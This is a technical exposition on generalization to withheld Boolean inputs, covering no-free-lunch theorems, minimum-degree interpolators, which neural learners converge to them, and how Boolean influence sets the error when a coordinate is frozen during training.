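Suppose each label on U is an independent fair coin toss. Whatever method it uses, a ±1-valued predictor is right on each missing string with probability ½, so its expected error rate on U is ½. This is the simplest case of the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the result with bowls of oatmeal. Temperature, colour and smell each have two values, which gives eight kinds of bowl, and the learner knows for six of them whether they are tasty. There are four ways to label the other two. Any classifier gets both labels right under one of these labellings, one right under two, and neither right under the fourth. The counts are the same for the majority vote with a withheld pair. In the running example, with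 eight missing labels, every ±1-valued predictor makes four mistakes under 70 of the 256 labellings and no mistakes under one.

The predictors are no longer equal under squared loss. If a predictor outputs p and the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected loss is

½(p − 1)² + ½(p + 1)² = p² + 1.

The expected loss is lowest at p = 0, where it equals 1, so no predictor does better on U than the constant 0. A predictor that outputs ±1 has an expected loss of 2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention that the theorems are usually stated for the number of errors and need not hold for other losses.

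This argument depends entirely on the coin-toss assumption, which implies that the seen labels carry no information about the missing ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an earlier analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described such a universe as one "in which learning is impossible". *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) also traces the result to treating all possibilities as equally likely.

The argument needs only that, given the seen labels, each missing label is equally likely to take either value. A uniform distribution over all labellings meets this condition, but so does one that gives probability ½ each to f and xₖ · f, which have opposite labels on U. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) likewise points out that some non-uniform distributions make the loss independent of the algorithm.

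This premise can fail when the target is structured. Suppose someone knows that the target in the running example applies the same unknown rule to whichever window the pointer x₁ selects. A rule assigns +1 or −1 to each of the four patterns of a window, so there are sixteen possible rules, and the training strings with x₁ = −1 determine which one applies. The target is then the only one of the 256 interpolators that is a pointer function of this kind. A learner that considers only such functions has an error rate of 0 on U for all sixteen rules.

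Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that the theorems are not an argument for assuming a uniform distribution over targets. He expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors, one for the algorithm and one for the distribution of targets, so performance depends on how well the two align. On this account, knowing only that the distribution is non-uniform gives no reason to favour any particular algorithm.

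Wolpert argued in 1996 that users have no formal justification for an algorithm unless they can show that the true distribution favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform distribution needs a justification too, and that Wolpert has not given one. They defend a weaker claim, which requires no distribution over targets: every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. With a frozen bit, one such situation is a target whose labels on U are the opposite of the learner's. The learner is then wrong on all of U, while an algorithm that always outputs this target is right everywhere.

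Even if real targets are structured, a learner may still fail on the withheld strings, because GOTU withholds them systematically. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real-world problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks' built-in biases suit it well, which is plausible for ordinary samples. However, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* proves that a bias towards simple labellings works on structured targets only if the training data are "broad enough", and it uses this result to justify random training data.

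Different measures of simplicity can also favour different functions. Abbe and colleagues (2022) suggest that f may have a shorter description than the function that ignores x₂, because f applies the same parity rule to both windows, whereas the other function switches between x₃ and x₃x₄. A learner that favoured short descriptions might therefore choose f. But half of the squared weight of f is on monomials of degree 3, compared with a quarter for the other function, so a learner that favoured low degree would prefer the function that ignores x₂.

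### When the data do fix the target

Some assumptions about the target remove the ambiguity. Suppose the target f belongs to a linear family of functions H, meaning that H contains all sums and multiples of its members. The seen labels determine f within H exactly when no nonzero member of H vanishes everywhere on the seen region.

If two members of H fit the data, their difference is also in H and is zero on the seen region. If only the zero function in H is zero there, the two members are equal. If some nonzero v in H is zero there, then f + cv fits the data for every number c. So either exactly one function in H fits the data, or infinitely many do.

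Applied to four families with d = 15, the criterion gives the following results. The third column counts the distinct strings available in training.

| Family and training data | Numbers that specify a member | Seen strings | Numbers left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear with a constant, one frozen bit | 16 | 16,384 | 1 |
| Linear without a constant, one frozen bit | 15 | 16,384 | 0 |
| Degree at most 2, strings with at most two entries of −1 | 121 | 121 | 0 |
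| Permutation-invariant, one frozen bit | 16 | 16,384 | 1 |

**Linear functions with a constant.** A member has the form a + b₁x₁ + … + b_dx_d. When xₖ = +1, the terms a and bₖxₖ merge into the single constant a + bₖ. The function vanishes on the seen region only if a + bₖ = 0 and every other coefficient is 0, which leaves the multiples of 1 − xₖ. The training data thus fix all the other coefficients but only the sum of a and bₖ. Abbe and colleagues (2024) find the same thing in the training loss of a linear network. If the network has learned the coefficients a′ and bᵢ′, half its mean squared error on the seen region is

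½[(a′ + bₖ′) − (a + bₖ)]² + ½ Σ (bᵢ′ − bᵢ)², with the sum over i ≠ k.

An error in a′ can cancel an error in bₖ′ without raising this loss, as in the one-bit model a + b·x₂. Detecting these errors would require a labelled string from U.

**Linear functions without a constant.** With a = 0, the condition a + bₖ = 0 forces bₖ = 0, so only the zero function vanishes on the seen region and the data determine the target. The coefficient bₖ is the average label on the seen region. This result depends entirely on the assumption that a = 0. If every training label is +1, the only function in this family that fits the data is xₖ, which is wrong on all of U if the true target is the constant 1.

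The reversal symmetry of the majority vote also explains this result. Linear functions without a constant term have the same symmetry: they are odd, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x). With one frozen bit, reversing every bit of a string in U gives a seen string, so the seen labels determine any odd function.

**Functions of low degree.** Let the seen region consist of all strings with at most r entries of −1. Abbe and colleagues prove that for every function f on the cube there is exactly one function of degree at most r that agrees with f on this region. Any r + 1 bits of a seen string include at least one +1, so the product of the corresponding factors xᵢ − 1 is zero. For r = 2 and the first three bits, expanding this product gives

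x₁x₂x₃ = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 1.

Replacements of this kind reduce any function to a polynomial of degree r or less without changing its seen values. This polynomial is unique. Each monomial of degree at most r corresponds to a set of at most r positions, and each seen string corresponds to such a set too, namely the positions of its −1s. There are therefore as many coefficients as seen labels. The replacements show that each possible set of labels has coefficients that match it, so by linear algebra it has only one such choice of coefficients.

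In the table, 121 strings, or 0.4% of the cube, determine a function of degree 2, while half of the cube does not determine a linear function with a constant. The seen strings determine the target within a family only if any two functions in the family differ on at least one of those strings, and adding more strings of the same kind may not achieve this. The assumption about degree must also be true. If the target is x₁x₂x₃, the right-hand side of the formula above fits every seen string but equals 7 at x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −1, where the correct value is −1.

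A permutation-invariant function gives the same output however the bits are reordered, so its output depends only on the number of −1s, which runs from 0 to d. With one bit frozen at +1, the seen strings cover every count except d, which occurs only in the string of all −1s. Every other string in U is a reordering of some seen string and must have the same label. Parity of all d bits is permutation-invariant, and Abbe and colleagues use it as their example of a target that a suitably symmetric model could learn without seeing every input. For d = 15, a symmetric model that fits the seen region but mislabels the all −1 string has a GOTU error of only 4/16,384, or about 0.0002.

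The same researchers tested whether a preference for symmetry would help a transformer. They arranged fifteen bits in a circle, took as the target the sum of the products of every three consecutive bits, and withheld every string that begins with three −1s. Rotating the circle does not change the target, and any string with at least one +1 has a rotation in the seen region, so the symmetry determines every label except that of the all −1 string. During training, they added a penalty for the squared difference between the network's outputs on a random string and on a random reordering of it. Over ten runs, the mean squared error was 0.95 with the penalty and 8.14 without it. These figures appear to be averages over the whole cube, because the formula above gives 7 instead of −1 on an eighth of the strings, which would produce an error of 8.

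The experiment is not strictly GOTU because the penalty uses unlabelled strings from the whole cube, including U. The penalty also covers all reorderings, but the target is not invariant under all of them. This mismatch may explain part of the remaining error.

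## The lowest-degree function that fits the data

With bit k frozen at 1, the interpolator f + (1 − xₖ)Δ has a GOTU error under squared loss equal to the average of 4Δ² over U, which can be any nonnegative number. Predicting a trained network's error therefore requires a rule that selects one Δ.

Abbe and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that gradient descent on transformers and multi-layer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) learns low-degree monomials first, and so ends at a low-degree fit. The 2024 paper turned this hypothesis into an exact definition, which needs a finer measure than the degree.

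### The degree profile

Let Wⱼ(g) be the sum of the squared coefficients of g on monomials of degree j. The degree profile of g lists these sums from the highest degree down:

DegP(g) = (W_d, W_{d−1}, …, W₁, W₀).

The majority of three bits has the profile (¼, 0, ¾, 0). Profiles are ordered like words in a dictionary, so the lower of two profiles is the one with the smaller entry at the first position where they differ. A function of lower degree therefore always has a lower profile, however large its coefficients. For example, 100x₁x₂ has a lower profile than 0.01x₁x₂x₃.

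The minimum-degree interpolator is the function with the lowest degree profile among all real-valued functions that agree with the target on the whole seen region.

Abbe and colleagues (2024) show why the maximum degree alone is too weak with the target x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ and x₁ frozen at +1. Three of the functions that fit are:

| Function | Degree | (W₄, W₃, W₂, W₁, W₀) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ | 3 | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
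| x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | 2 | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| x₂ + x₃x₄ | 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) |

The last two have the same degree, but the second still contains x₁x₂, which x₂ can replace. Infinitely many other fits have degree 2, such as x₃x₄ + t·x₁x₂ + (1 − t)x₂ for any number t. Their GOTU error is 4 + 4(1 − t)², so minimizing only the maximum degree would not determine the error. Minimizing the degree profile leaves only t = 0, with an error of 8.

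The profile can also distinguish functions whose monomials all have the same degree. Suppose the seen region consists of the strings with x₁ = x₂, and the target is x₁ + x₂. The function 2x₁ also fits the data, but its squared weight on degree 1 is 4, compared with 2 for x₁ + x₂.

### Why there is only one

Suppose two different interpolators g and h tie for the lowest profile. Their average m = (g + h)/2 is also an interpolator, because g and h both equal f on the seen region. If a monomial has coefficient a in g and b in h, its squared coefficient in m is

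((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − ((a − b)/2)².

Now add this up over all monomials of degree j. Since Wⱼ(g) = Wⱼ(h), the result is

Wⱼ(m) = Wⱼ(g) − ¼ Σ (a − b)².

No entry of the profile goes up, and at least one goes down because g and h differ in some coefficient. So m has a lower profile than g and h, which contradicts the assumption that theirs was the lowest.

The proof works only if real-valued functions are allowed. If the seen region is again x₁ = x₂ but the target is x₁, the functions x₁ and x₂ both fit the data, have values ±1, and have the same profile. Their average ½(x₁ + x₂) has half the squared weight of either one and is the minimum-degree interpolator. It outputs 0 on every string in U, where the two bits disagree.

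### Computing it

Every interpolator is f plus multiples of the generators of the vanishing ideal, so its coefficients depend linearly on the unknown coefficients of the Δs. Each Wⱼ is then quadratic in these unknowns. The method minimizes W_d first, keeps only the solutions that achieve the minimum, minimizes W_{d−1} among them, and continues down to W₀, solving a least-squares problem at each step.

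Coordinates that affect neither the target nor membership in U can be left out. Averaging an interpolator over the values of such a coordinate gives another interpolator, without the monomials that contain the coordinate and with the others unchanged. The majority of three bits therefore has the same minimum-degree interpolator when d = 40 as when d = 3.

Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. The generator is v = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). Since v is zero unless x₁ = x₂ = −1, multiplying it by x₁ or x₂ only changes its sign, and Δ = a + bx₃ covers every case. Expanding Maj + (a + bx₃)v gives these coefficients:

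| Degree | Coefficients | Squared weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | b − ½ on x₁x₂x₃ | (b − ½)² |
| 2 | a on x₁x₂, −b on x₁x₃ and on x₂x₃ | a² + 2b² |
| 1 | ½ − a on x₁ and on x₂, ½ + b on x₃ | 2(½ − a)² + (½ + b)² |
| 0 | a | a² |

The weight on degree 3 is zero when b = ½. The weight on degree 2 is then a² + ½, which is smallest at a = 0. No unknowns remain, and the minimum-degree interpolator is

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

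Majority has no squared weight on degree 2, but the interpolator has ½ there, because the rule removes the ¼ on degree 3 however much weight this adds to lower degrees. The total squared weight doubles, from 1 to 2.

On U, where x₁ = x₂ = −1, the formula reduces to −1 + 2x₃. It gives +1 when x₃ = +1 and −3 when x₃ = −1, but the correct label is −1 in both cases. The interpolator differs from the target by 2x₃, so its squared error is 4 on each string. A function that output +1 on both strings would have the same GOTU error. Judged only by the sign of its output, the interpolator is right on one string and wrong on the other.

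The interpolator also lacks the reversal symmetry of majority. Abbe and colleagues trained four kinds of model on this example with d = 40, including a transformer and a multi-layer perceptron, and none recovered the symmetric function.

### What the rule gives when coordinates are frozen

The calculation is unnecessary when one or more coordinates are frozen at +1, because the minimum-degree interpolator is then always the frozen function, which is the target with each frozen bit set to +1.

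To see this, take an interpolator g with at least one monomial that contains a frozen bit, and let D be the highest degree of any such monomial. Replacing the frozen bits with +1 throughout the expansion of g gives a function that still fits, since those bits are +1 in every seen string. Each monomial that contained a frozen bit now has degree below D. The entries of the profile above degree D have not changed and W_D has gone down, so g did not have the lowest profile.

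The minimum-degree interpolator therefore ignores the frozen bits. Only one interpolator does so, because the seen strings include every pattern of the other bits.

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) uses this argument to show that the minimum-degree interpolator cannot equal a target that depends on frozen bits. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* uses it to show that its transformer did not follow the rule on the target "all bits are 1". The interpolator ignores the five bits that were always 1 in training, so it gives the same output for the all-ones string and a string whose only 0 is among those five bits. The transformer distinguished the two strings. Abbe and colleagues regard this as a boundary case because the target depends on every coordinate.

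In the running example, with x₂ frozen, the minimum-degree interpolator is

½x₃ + ½x₁x₃ + ½x₃x₄ − ½x₁x₃x₄.

This is the function that ignores x₂ from the earlier table of interpolators. Here are the same four functions, now in order of degree profile:

| Interpolator | (W₄, W₃, W₂, W₁, W₀) | GOTU error |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen function | (0, ¼, ½, ¼, 0) | 2 |
| Target f | (0, ½, ½, 0, 0) | 0 |
| ½(1 + x₂)f | (1/16, 3/16, 3/16, 1/16, 0) | 1 |
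| x₂f | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0) | 4 |

The target and the frozen function both have degree 3, because freezing x₂ does not change the monomial x₁x₃x₄. The frozen function has the lower profile because its weight on degree 3 is ¼, compared with ½ for the target. The frozen function comes first in the table despite its error of 2, which is four times the Boolean influence of x₂, and the target comes second, so the order of the profiles also differs from the order of the errors.

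### Which learners reach it

The definition makes no reference to training, so each learner needs its own proof. Abbe and colleagues have three theorems and a conjecture:

| Learner | Target | Unseen region | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | Depends on a fixed number P of bits | Any patterns of those bits | Number of features, then d, goes to infinity | Proved |
| Diagonal linear network, two or more layers | Linear | One frozen bit | Initial weights shrink to zero | Proved |
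| Fully connected linear network, two layers | Linear | One frozen bit | Initial weights shrink to zero | Proved under extra conditions |
| Fully connected linear network, more layers | Linear | One frozen bit | Initial weights shrink to zero | Conjectured |

A **random features model** is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial values. Its output is a weighted sum of N features σ(⟨w, x⟩ + b), where σ is the activation function. Training adjusts only the weights in this sum, which I call the output weights and write as the vector a.

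Gradient descent on squared loss, starting from a = 0, reaches the fit with the smallest ‖a‖². This favours low degree because, for the same coefficient, a high-degree monomial adds more to ‖a‖². There are about dᵏ/k! monomials of degree k. By symmetry, they share equally, on average, in a feature's total squared weight, which stays bounded as d grows, so each receives a share of order 1/dᵏ at most. Producing a coefficient c on one of them therefore adds about c²dᵏ to ‖a‖², and producing a whole function g requires ‖a‖² of about Σ dᵏWₖ(g), up to constants. When d is large, any fixed reduction in Wₖ lowers this sum by more than the lower degrees can add, so minimizing it ranks functions by the dictionary order of their degree profiles. In the running example, the term ½x₃ in the training data can come from a coefficient t on x₂x₃ and ½ − t on x₃. Ignoring constants, these contribute d²t² +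 d(½ − t)² to ‖a‖², which is smallest at t = ½/(d + 1). The monomial x₂x₃, which contains the frozen bit, therefore keeps a share of 1/(d + 1), which vanishes as d grows.

The theorem for random features assumes that the first-layer weights and biases are Gaussian with variance 1/d. The activation function σ must be continuous, and σ(z)⁴ must have a finite average when z is Gaussian with variance 2. The average squared coefficient of a feature on each monomial of degree k ≤ P must be at least of order 1/dᵏ. Polynomial activations such as (1 + z)ᵖ with p ≥ P meet these conditions. With high probability, the learned function then differs from the minimum-degree interpolator by an error that tends to zero at every input as d grows.

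The last condition on the activation function rules out some common choices. With σ(z) = z², monomials of degree 1 and degree 2 are equally easy to represent, so training does not favor replacing one with the other. With ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero, odd degrees from 3 upwards are as hard to represent as the next even degree. Abbe and colleagues tested this on x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄x₅x₆ with x₁ frozen. A model with ReLU replaced x₁x₂x₃ with x₂x₃ but put equal weight on x₄x₅x₆ and x₁x₄x₅x₆. A model with (1 + z)⁶ learned the frozen function.

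**Diagonal linear networks.** The degree of a linear target can be reduced only by replacing xₖ with the constant 1, so a network reaches the minimum-degree interpolator if its coefficient on xₖ goes to zero. In a diagonal linear network, each input bit has its own chain of L weights, whose product is the bit's coefficient, and a single bias b supplies the constant. The theorem requires L ≥ 2 and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. All parameters start at independent uniform values between −α and α, with α at most ½. For every ε > 0, if α is small enough, then with probability 1 the training loss goes to zero and the coefficient on xₖ ends below ε in absolute value. The dimension d need not grow.

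The bias b fits the constant first because its gradient has full size from the start, while the gradient of each weight in a chain is multiplied by the chain's other weights, which are small. With a single layer, b and the coefficient on xₖ would have identical gradients, so from a start near zero each would fit half of the constant.

**Fully connected linear networks.** Here every input bit connects to every unit of the first layer. Because xₖ = 1 throughout training, the first-layer weights on xₖ have the same gradients as the first-layer biases. It is therefore enough to show that the first-layer biases contribute almost nothing to the learned constant. Abbe and colleagues prove this for two layers under gradient flow, as the initial scale α goes to zero, with two further conditions:

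- The target depends on at least one bit that is not frozen.
- At the start, the squared norm of the second-layer weights exceeds that of the first-layer weights plus a fixed multiple of that of the first-layer biases.

The second condition is restrictive. It would usually fail if all weights started at a similar size, because the first layer has many weights for each weight in the second. Abbe and colleagues need it only for the middle stage of their proof, in which the network learns the other coefficients while the first-layer biases stay small.

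They conjecture that the result holds at every depth and without this condition. The first stage of the proof, in which the last layer's bias learns the constant, extends to deeper networks, as does the final stage, in which the parameters barely move, but the middle stage has not been proved for them. In an experiment with four layers of width 256 and a linear target on 13 bits, the contributions of all biases except the last layer's approached zero as the researchers reduced the initial weights.

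### Later results

Pushkin and colleagues extended the random features theorem differently, by keeping d fixed and letting the variance ε of the first-layer weights and biases go to zero after the number of features has gone to infinity. The target can be any polynomial, the inputs any real numbers and the withheld region any set, provided that the activation function is a polynomial with no zero coefficients and a high enough degree to fit the target. But the theorem guarantees only that the learned function has the lowest possible maximum degree. In the running example, both the target and the frozen function meet that condition. On the Boolean cube, a monomial of degree k incurs a penalty of about 1/εᵏ in this regime, so the argument above suggests that the model minimizes the whole degree profile, although the theorem does not state this.

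*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) starts from the rule. It assumes that d hidden bits generate m observed bits, and proves that the minimum-degree solution of any task then has degree at most d, however large m is. The theorem does not establish that a particular network reaches that solution.

Ma and colleagues compare transformers with this rule. On the product of two bits with (−1, −1) withheld, the minimum-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is negative on the withheld pattern, where the correct output is 1. Their default transformer scored 0% on that pattern, which is consistent with this function, but any other negative output would have given the same score.

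## Boolean influence and the error from one frozen coordinate

With one coordinate frozen at +1, the minimum-degree interpolator is the frozen function, which ignores xₖ and gives each string in U the label of the seen string that differs from it only in bit k. That label is wrong when flipping xₖ changes the target's value. The Boolean influence of xₖ measures how often this happens, and the error of the frozen function is a fixed multiple of that influence.

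### Two definitions of influence

O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, introduces influence through elections. A function with values ±1 is a voting rule for two candidates, and each bit is one vote. Voter k is pivotal on a string x if changing that vote alone changes the result. The influence of k is the probability that k is pivotal on a uniformly random string:

Infₖ(f) = P[f(x) ≠ f(x with bit k flipped)].

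*Influence and Stability* (Bun, 2022) describes influence as the probability of casting the swing vote in a random election. In a majority vote of three, a voter casts the swing vote when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so each voter has influence ½. If one voter alone decides the result, that voter has influence 1 and the others have influence 0.

Geometrically, flipping bit k moves along an edge of the cube, and Infₖ(f) is the fraction of edges in that direction whose ends have different labels. In the canonical holdout, every edge in that direction joins a seen string to an unseen one.

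The other definition uses the Fourier-Walsh expansion. It adds up the squared coefficients of all monomials that contain xₖ:

Infₖ(f) = Σ f̂(T)², with the sum over sets T that contain k.

For the majority of three bits, x₁ appears in ½x₁ and in −½x₁x₂x₃, so its influence is ¼ + ¼ = ½, as before.

To see why the definitions agree, split the target into two parts:

f(x) = A(x) + xₖ · B(x).

A contains the monomials without xₖ, and B contains those with xₖ, after removing xₖ from each, so neither depends on xₖ. The target f equals A + B when xₖ = +1 and A − B when xₖ = −1, so B is half the difference between these two values. O'Donnell calls B the discrete derivative of f.

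If f has values ±1, the difference is ±2 when k is pivotal and 0 when it is not. B² is therefore 1 where k is pivotal and 0 elsewhere, so its average E[B²] is the probability in the first definition. The coefficients of B are the coefficients of f on the monomials that contain xₖ. By Parseval's identity, E[B²] is also the sum of their squares, as in the second definition.

In the running example with x₂ frozen, the parts are

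A = ½(1 − x₁)x₃x₄ and B = ½(1 + x₁)x₃.

B equals x₃ when x₁ = +1 and 0 when x₁ = −1, so E[B²] = ½. The squared coefficients of the two monomials that contain x₂ are ¼ each, so they also sum to ½.

For targets with other real values, E[B²] still equals the sum of squared coefficients, and O'Donnell defines influence as E[B²]. Influence is then a different quantity from the probability that a flip changes the output. For example, Abbe and colleagues (2022) used the target 1 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₃ − … + 12x₁₁ in an experiment on linear networks. Flipping any bit always changes the output, but the influences range from 4 for x₁ to 144 for x₁₁.

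### The error of an arbitrary interpolator

Any interpolator g can be split in the same way, as g = C + xₖD. On the seen region xₖ is +1, so C + D must equal A + B. Replacing C with A + B − D gives

g = (A + B) + (xₖ − 1)D.

The training data fix A + B and leave D completely open. D describes how the learned function depends on the frozen bit, just as B describes how the target depends on it. On U the target equals A − B and the interpolator equals A + B − 2D. These differ by 2(D − B), so under squared loss

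GOTU error = 4E[(D − B)²].

Averaging over U gives the same result as averaging over the whole cube, because neither B nor D depends on xₖ. The Δ in the earlier formula f + (1 − xₖ)Δ corresponds to B − D on U.

Expanding the square separates the error into three terms:

GOTU error = 4(E[B²] + E[D²] − 2E[BD]).

E[B²] is the influence of xₖ on the target, and E[D²] is its influence on the learned function. If the learned function ignores xₖ, only the E[B²] term remains. If it uses xₖ, the error falls below this only when 2E[BD] is greater than E[D²], which requires D to resemble B. But the seen labels depend only on the sum A + B, so we cannot tell from them whether a given D resembles B.

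### The frozen function

The frozen function has D = 0, and its GOTU error is therefore

4E[B²] = 4Infₖ(f).

Lemma 1 of the 2022 paper states the result with a different constant: ½E[(f − f₋ₖ)²] = Infₖ(f), where f₋ₖ is the frozen function and the average is over the whole cube. In the proof, setting xₖ to +1 moves the coefficient of each monomial containing xₖ to the same monomial with xₖ removed. Each of these coefficients therefore appears twice in f − f₋ₖ, once with its original sign and once with the opposite sign. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared difference is then twice the influence.

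In the running example,

f − f₋₂ = ½x₂x₃ + ½x₁x₂x₃ − ½x₃ − ½x₁x₃.

The four squared coefficients add up to 1, and half of that is ½, the influence of x₂.

Lemma 1 compares two fixed functions, so it predicts a trained network's error only if we also assume that training leads to the frozen function. Abbe and colleagues (2024) prove this for some linear networks with linear targets. In their Remark 21, the GOTU error is 4Infₖ(f) + O(ε), where ε bounds the coefficient that the network places on xₖ. With a linear target, B is the true coefficient b and D is the learned coefficient c, so the error is 4(b − c)² = 4b² − 8bc + 4c². For b = 1 and c = 0.01, this is about 3.92, compared with 4 when c = 0.

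Lemma 1 and Remark 21 agree because the GOTU error is four times the full-cube error under half-squared loss. The table gives the frozen function's error in each measure.

| Measure | Frozen function | Running example, x₂ frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Half-squared full-cube error | Infₖ(f) | ½ |
| Squared error on the full cube | 2Infₖ(f) | 1 |
| Squared error on U (GOTU error) | 4Infₖ(f) | 2 |
| Error rate on U, for ±1-valued targets | Infₖ(f) | ½ |
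| Error rate on the full cube, for ±1-valued targets | Infₖ(f)/2 | ¼ |

The error rates follow from the flipping definition. On a string in U, the frozen function outputs the label from the other end of the edge, so it is wrong exactly when k is pivotal. The half-squared error on the full cube equals the error rate on U, even though the first is an average over all strings and the second over only half of them. In the running example both are ½, although the frozen function mislabels only a quarter of the full cube.

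### Three interpolators compared

Abbe and colleagues (2022) compare the frozen function with the interpolator that has the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which equals f on the seen region and 0 on U. This interpolator has D = ½(A + B), so D − B = ½(A − B), which is half the target's value on U. If the target takes values ±1, the GOTU error is E[(A − B)²] = 1, regardless of the frozen bit's influence.

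| Interpolator | D | Half-squared full-cube error, ±1-valued target | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen function | 0 | Infₖ(f) | ½ |
| Smallest sum of squared coefficients | ½(A + B) | ¼ | ¼ |
| Target f | B | 0 | 0 |

For targets with values ±1, if the influence exceeds ¼, the frozen function mislabels more than a quarter of the points in U and has a larger squared loss on U than the function that outputs 0 there.

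Squared loss and the error rate can rank the two functions differently. With an influence of ⅜, the frozen function labels 62.5% of U correctly, which is better than guessing, but its GOTU error is 1.5. It gets more labels wrong than right only when the influence exceeds ½. In the running example, every monomial of the target contains x₃, so x₃ has the maximum influence, 1, and freezing it gives a function that is wrong on all of U.

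### How the choice of target and coordinate matters

The same network, trained the same way, can therefore have very different errors depending on the target function. The table below applies the formula to three symmetric targets on 15 bits. AND equals +1 only when every bit is +1.

| Target on 15 bits | Influence of each bit | GOTU error of the frozen function |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/16,384 ≈ 0.00006 | 0.0002 |
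| Majority | 3,432/16,384 ≈ 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Parity | 1 | 4 |

For AND, a bit is pivotal only when the other 14 are all +1, so the frozen function is wrong on one of the 16,384 strings in U. This small error is not evidence that a network has learned the role of the frozen bit, since the frozen function ignores that bit. For majority, a bit is pivotal when the other 14 split evenly. O'Donnell approximates the influence of a bit as √(2/π)/√d for large d, so it shrinks slowly as d grows. For parity, flipping any bit changes the label on every string.

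The influence can also vary between coordinates of one target. In the running example, x₁, x₂ and x₄ have influence ½ and x₃ has influence 1. Their sum, 2.5, is the total influence of the function. O'Donnell shows that the total influence is also a weighted sum of degrees:

Σ Infₖ(f) = Σ |T| · f̂(T)²,

where |T| is the degree of the monomial for T. The formula holds because a monomial with three bits counts towards the influence of each of the three. Half of the running example's squared weight is on degree 2 and half on degree 3, which gives 2 · ½ + 3 · ½ = 2.5.

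If a researcher freezes each coordinate in turn and the network learns the frozen function every time, the average half-squared full-cube error is the total influence divided by d. Targets with more weight on high-degree monomials therefore have larger errors on average. In the running example, the average error is 0.625.

By the Poincaré inequality, the total influence of f is at least its variance, which is 1 for a ±1-valued function that takes each value equally often. At least one of the d coordinates of such a function therefore has influence 1/d or more, and freezing that coordinate gives the frozen function a GOTU error of at least 4/d.

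### Influence in Pointer Value Retrieval

In Boolean Pointer Value Retrieval, p pointer bits select one of 2ᵖ windows of width w, and a rule g maps the selected window to the label. In the simplest case, 2ᵖ more bits follow the pointer and the windows are cyclic, so a window that runs past the last bit continues from the first bit after the pointer. Each non-pointer bit then belongs to exactly w windows (for w up to 2ᵖ), at a different position in each.

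*Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2020) gives a well-known fact that simplifies the calculation. If we fix some of the other coordinates and average the influence of k over all the values they can take, we get Infₖ(f), because averaging B² in two stages gives the same value as averaging it all at once.

Here the coordinates to fix are the pointer bits. For most pointer values the selected window does not contain bit k, so its influence is 0. For each of the other w values, bit k sits at some position i of the window and has the influence that position i has on g. The average over all 2ᵖ pointer values is

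Infₖ(f) = (1/2ᵖ) · Σ Infᵢ(g), with the sum over i = 1, …, w.

The influence of a window bit is thus the total influence of g divided by the number of windows. Abbe and colleagues (2022) derive the same formula using Lemma 1 and apply it to three rules.

**Parity.** Every bit of the window is always pivotal, so each position has influence 1 and

Infₖ(f) = w/2ᵖ.

**Majority.** For odd w, a bit is pivotal when the other w − 1 bits split evenly. Writing C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m of n items, this gives

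Infₖ(f) = w · C(w − 1, (w − 1)/2)/2ᵖ⁺ʷ⁻¹.

For even w, a tie is possible, and Abbe and colleagues assign it the label 0. The influence of a window bit is then

Infₖ(f) = w · C(w − 1, w/2)/2ᵖ⁺ʷ.

Since the labels are no longer all ±1, influence can't be defined as the probability that flipping a bit changes the label. With w = 4, flipping one bit of the selected window changes the label with probability ¾, but only between 0 and +1 or between 0 and −1. B is half that change, ±½, so B² is ¼, and the influence of each position is ¾ · ¼ = 3/16.

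**Minimum.** The smallest bit in the window is +1 only if all the bits are +1. A bit is pivotal when the other w − 1 are all +1, which gives

Infₖ(f) = w/2ᵖ⁺ʷ⁻¹.

By symmetry, the maximum has the same influence.

With p = 4 there are sixteen windows and twenty input bits, and the formulas give these influences:

| Window width w | Parity | Majority | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.03125 | 0.0625 |
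| 3 | 0.1875 | 0.09375 | 0.046875 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.046875 | 0.03125 |
| 5 | 0.3125 | 0.1171875 | 0.01953125 |

The GOTU error of the frozen function is four times each influence value in the table. Parity with w = 4 has an influence of exactly ¼, so the frozen function has the same squared loss on U as an output of 0. For parity with w = 5, the frozen function has the higher loss. For majority and minimum, it has the lower loss at every width in the table.

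An extra pointer bit doubles the number of windows and so halves the influence for any fixed rule and width. Increasing the width puts each bit in more windows, but under majority and minimum it also makes the bit less likely to matter within a given window. Under minimum, the influence therefore falls from w = 3 onwards. Under majority with odd widths, it still grows, roughly in proportion to √w. Under parity, every bit in a window always matters, so the influence grows in proportion to w.

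Two results from O'Donnell's book limit how far other rules can depart from these values. A rule is monotone if changing a bit from −1 to +1 never changes the label from +1 to −1. For odd w, majority has the largest total influence of any monotone rule with values ±1, so at p = 4 and w = 3 a window bit's influence cannot exceed 0.09375 under any such rule. The Poincaré inequality implies a lower bound of 1/2ᵖ, or 0.0625 at p = 4, for every ±1-valued rule that outputs both labels equally often. Minimum can fall below this bound because most windows contain a −1 and so have the label −1.

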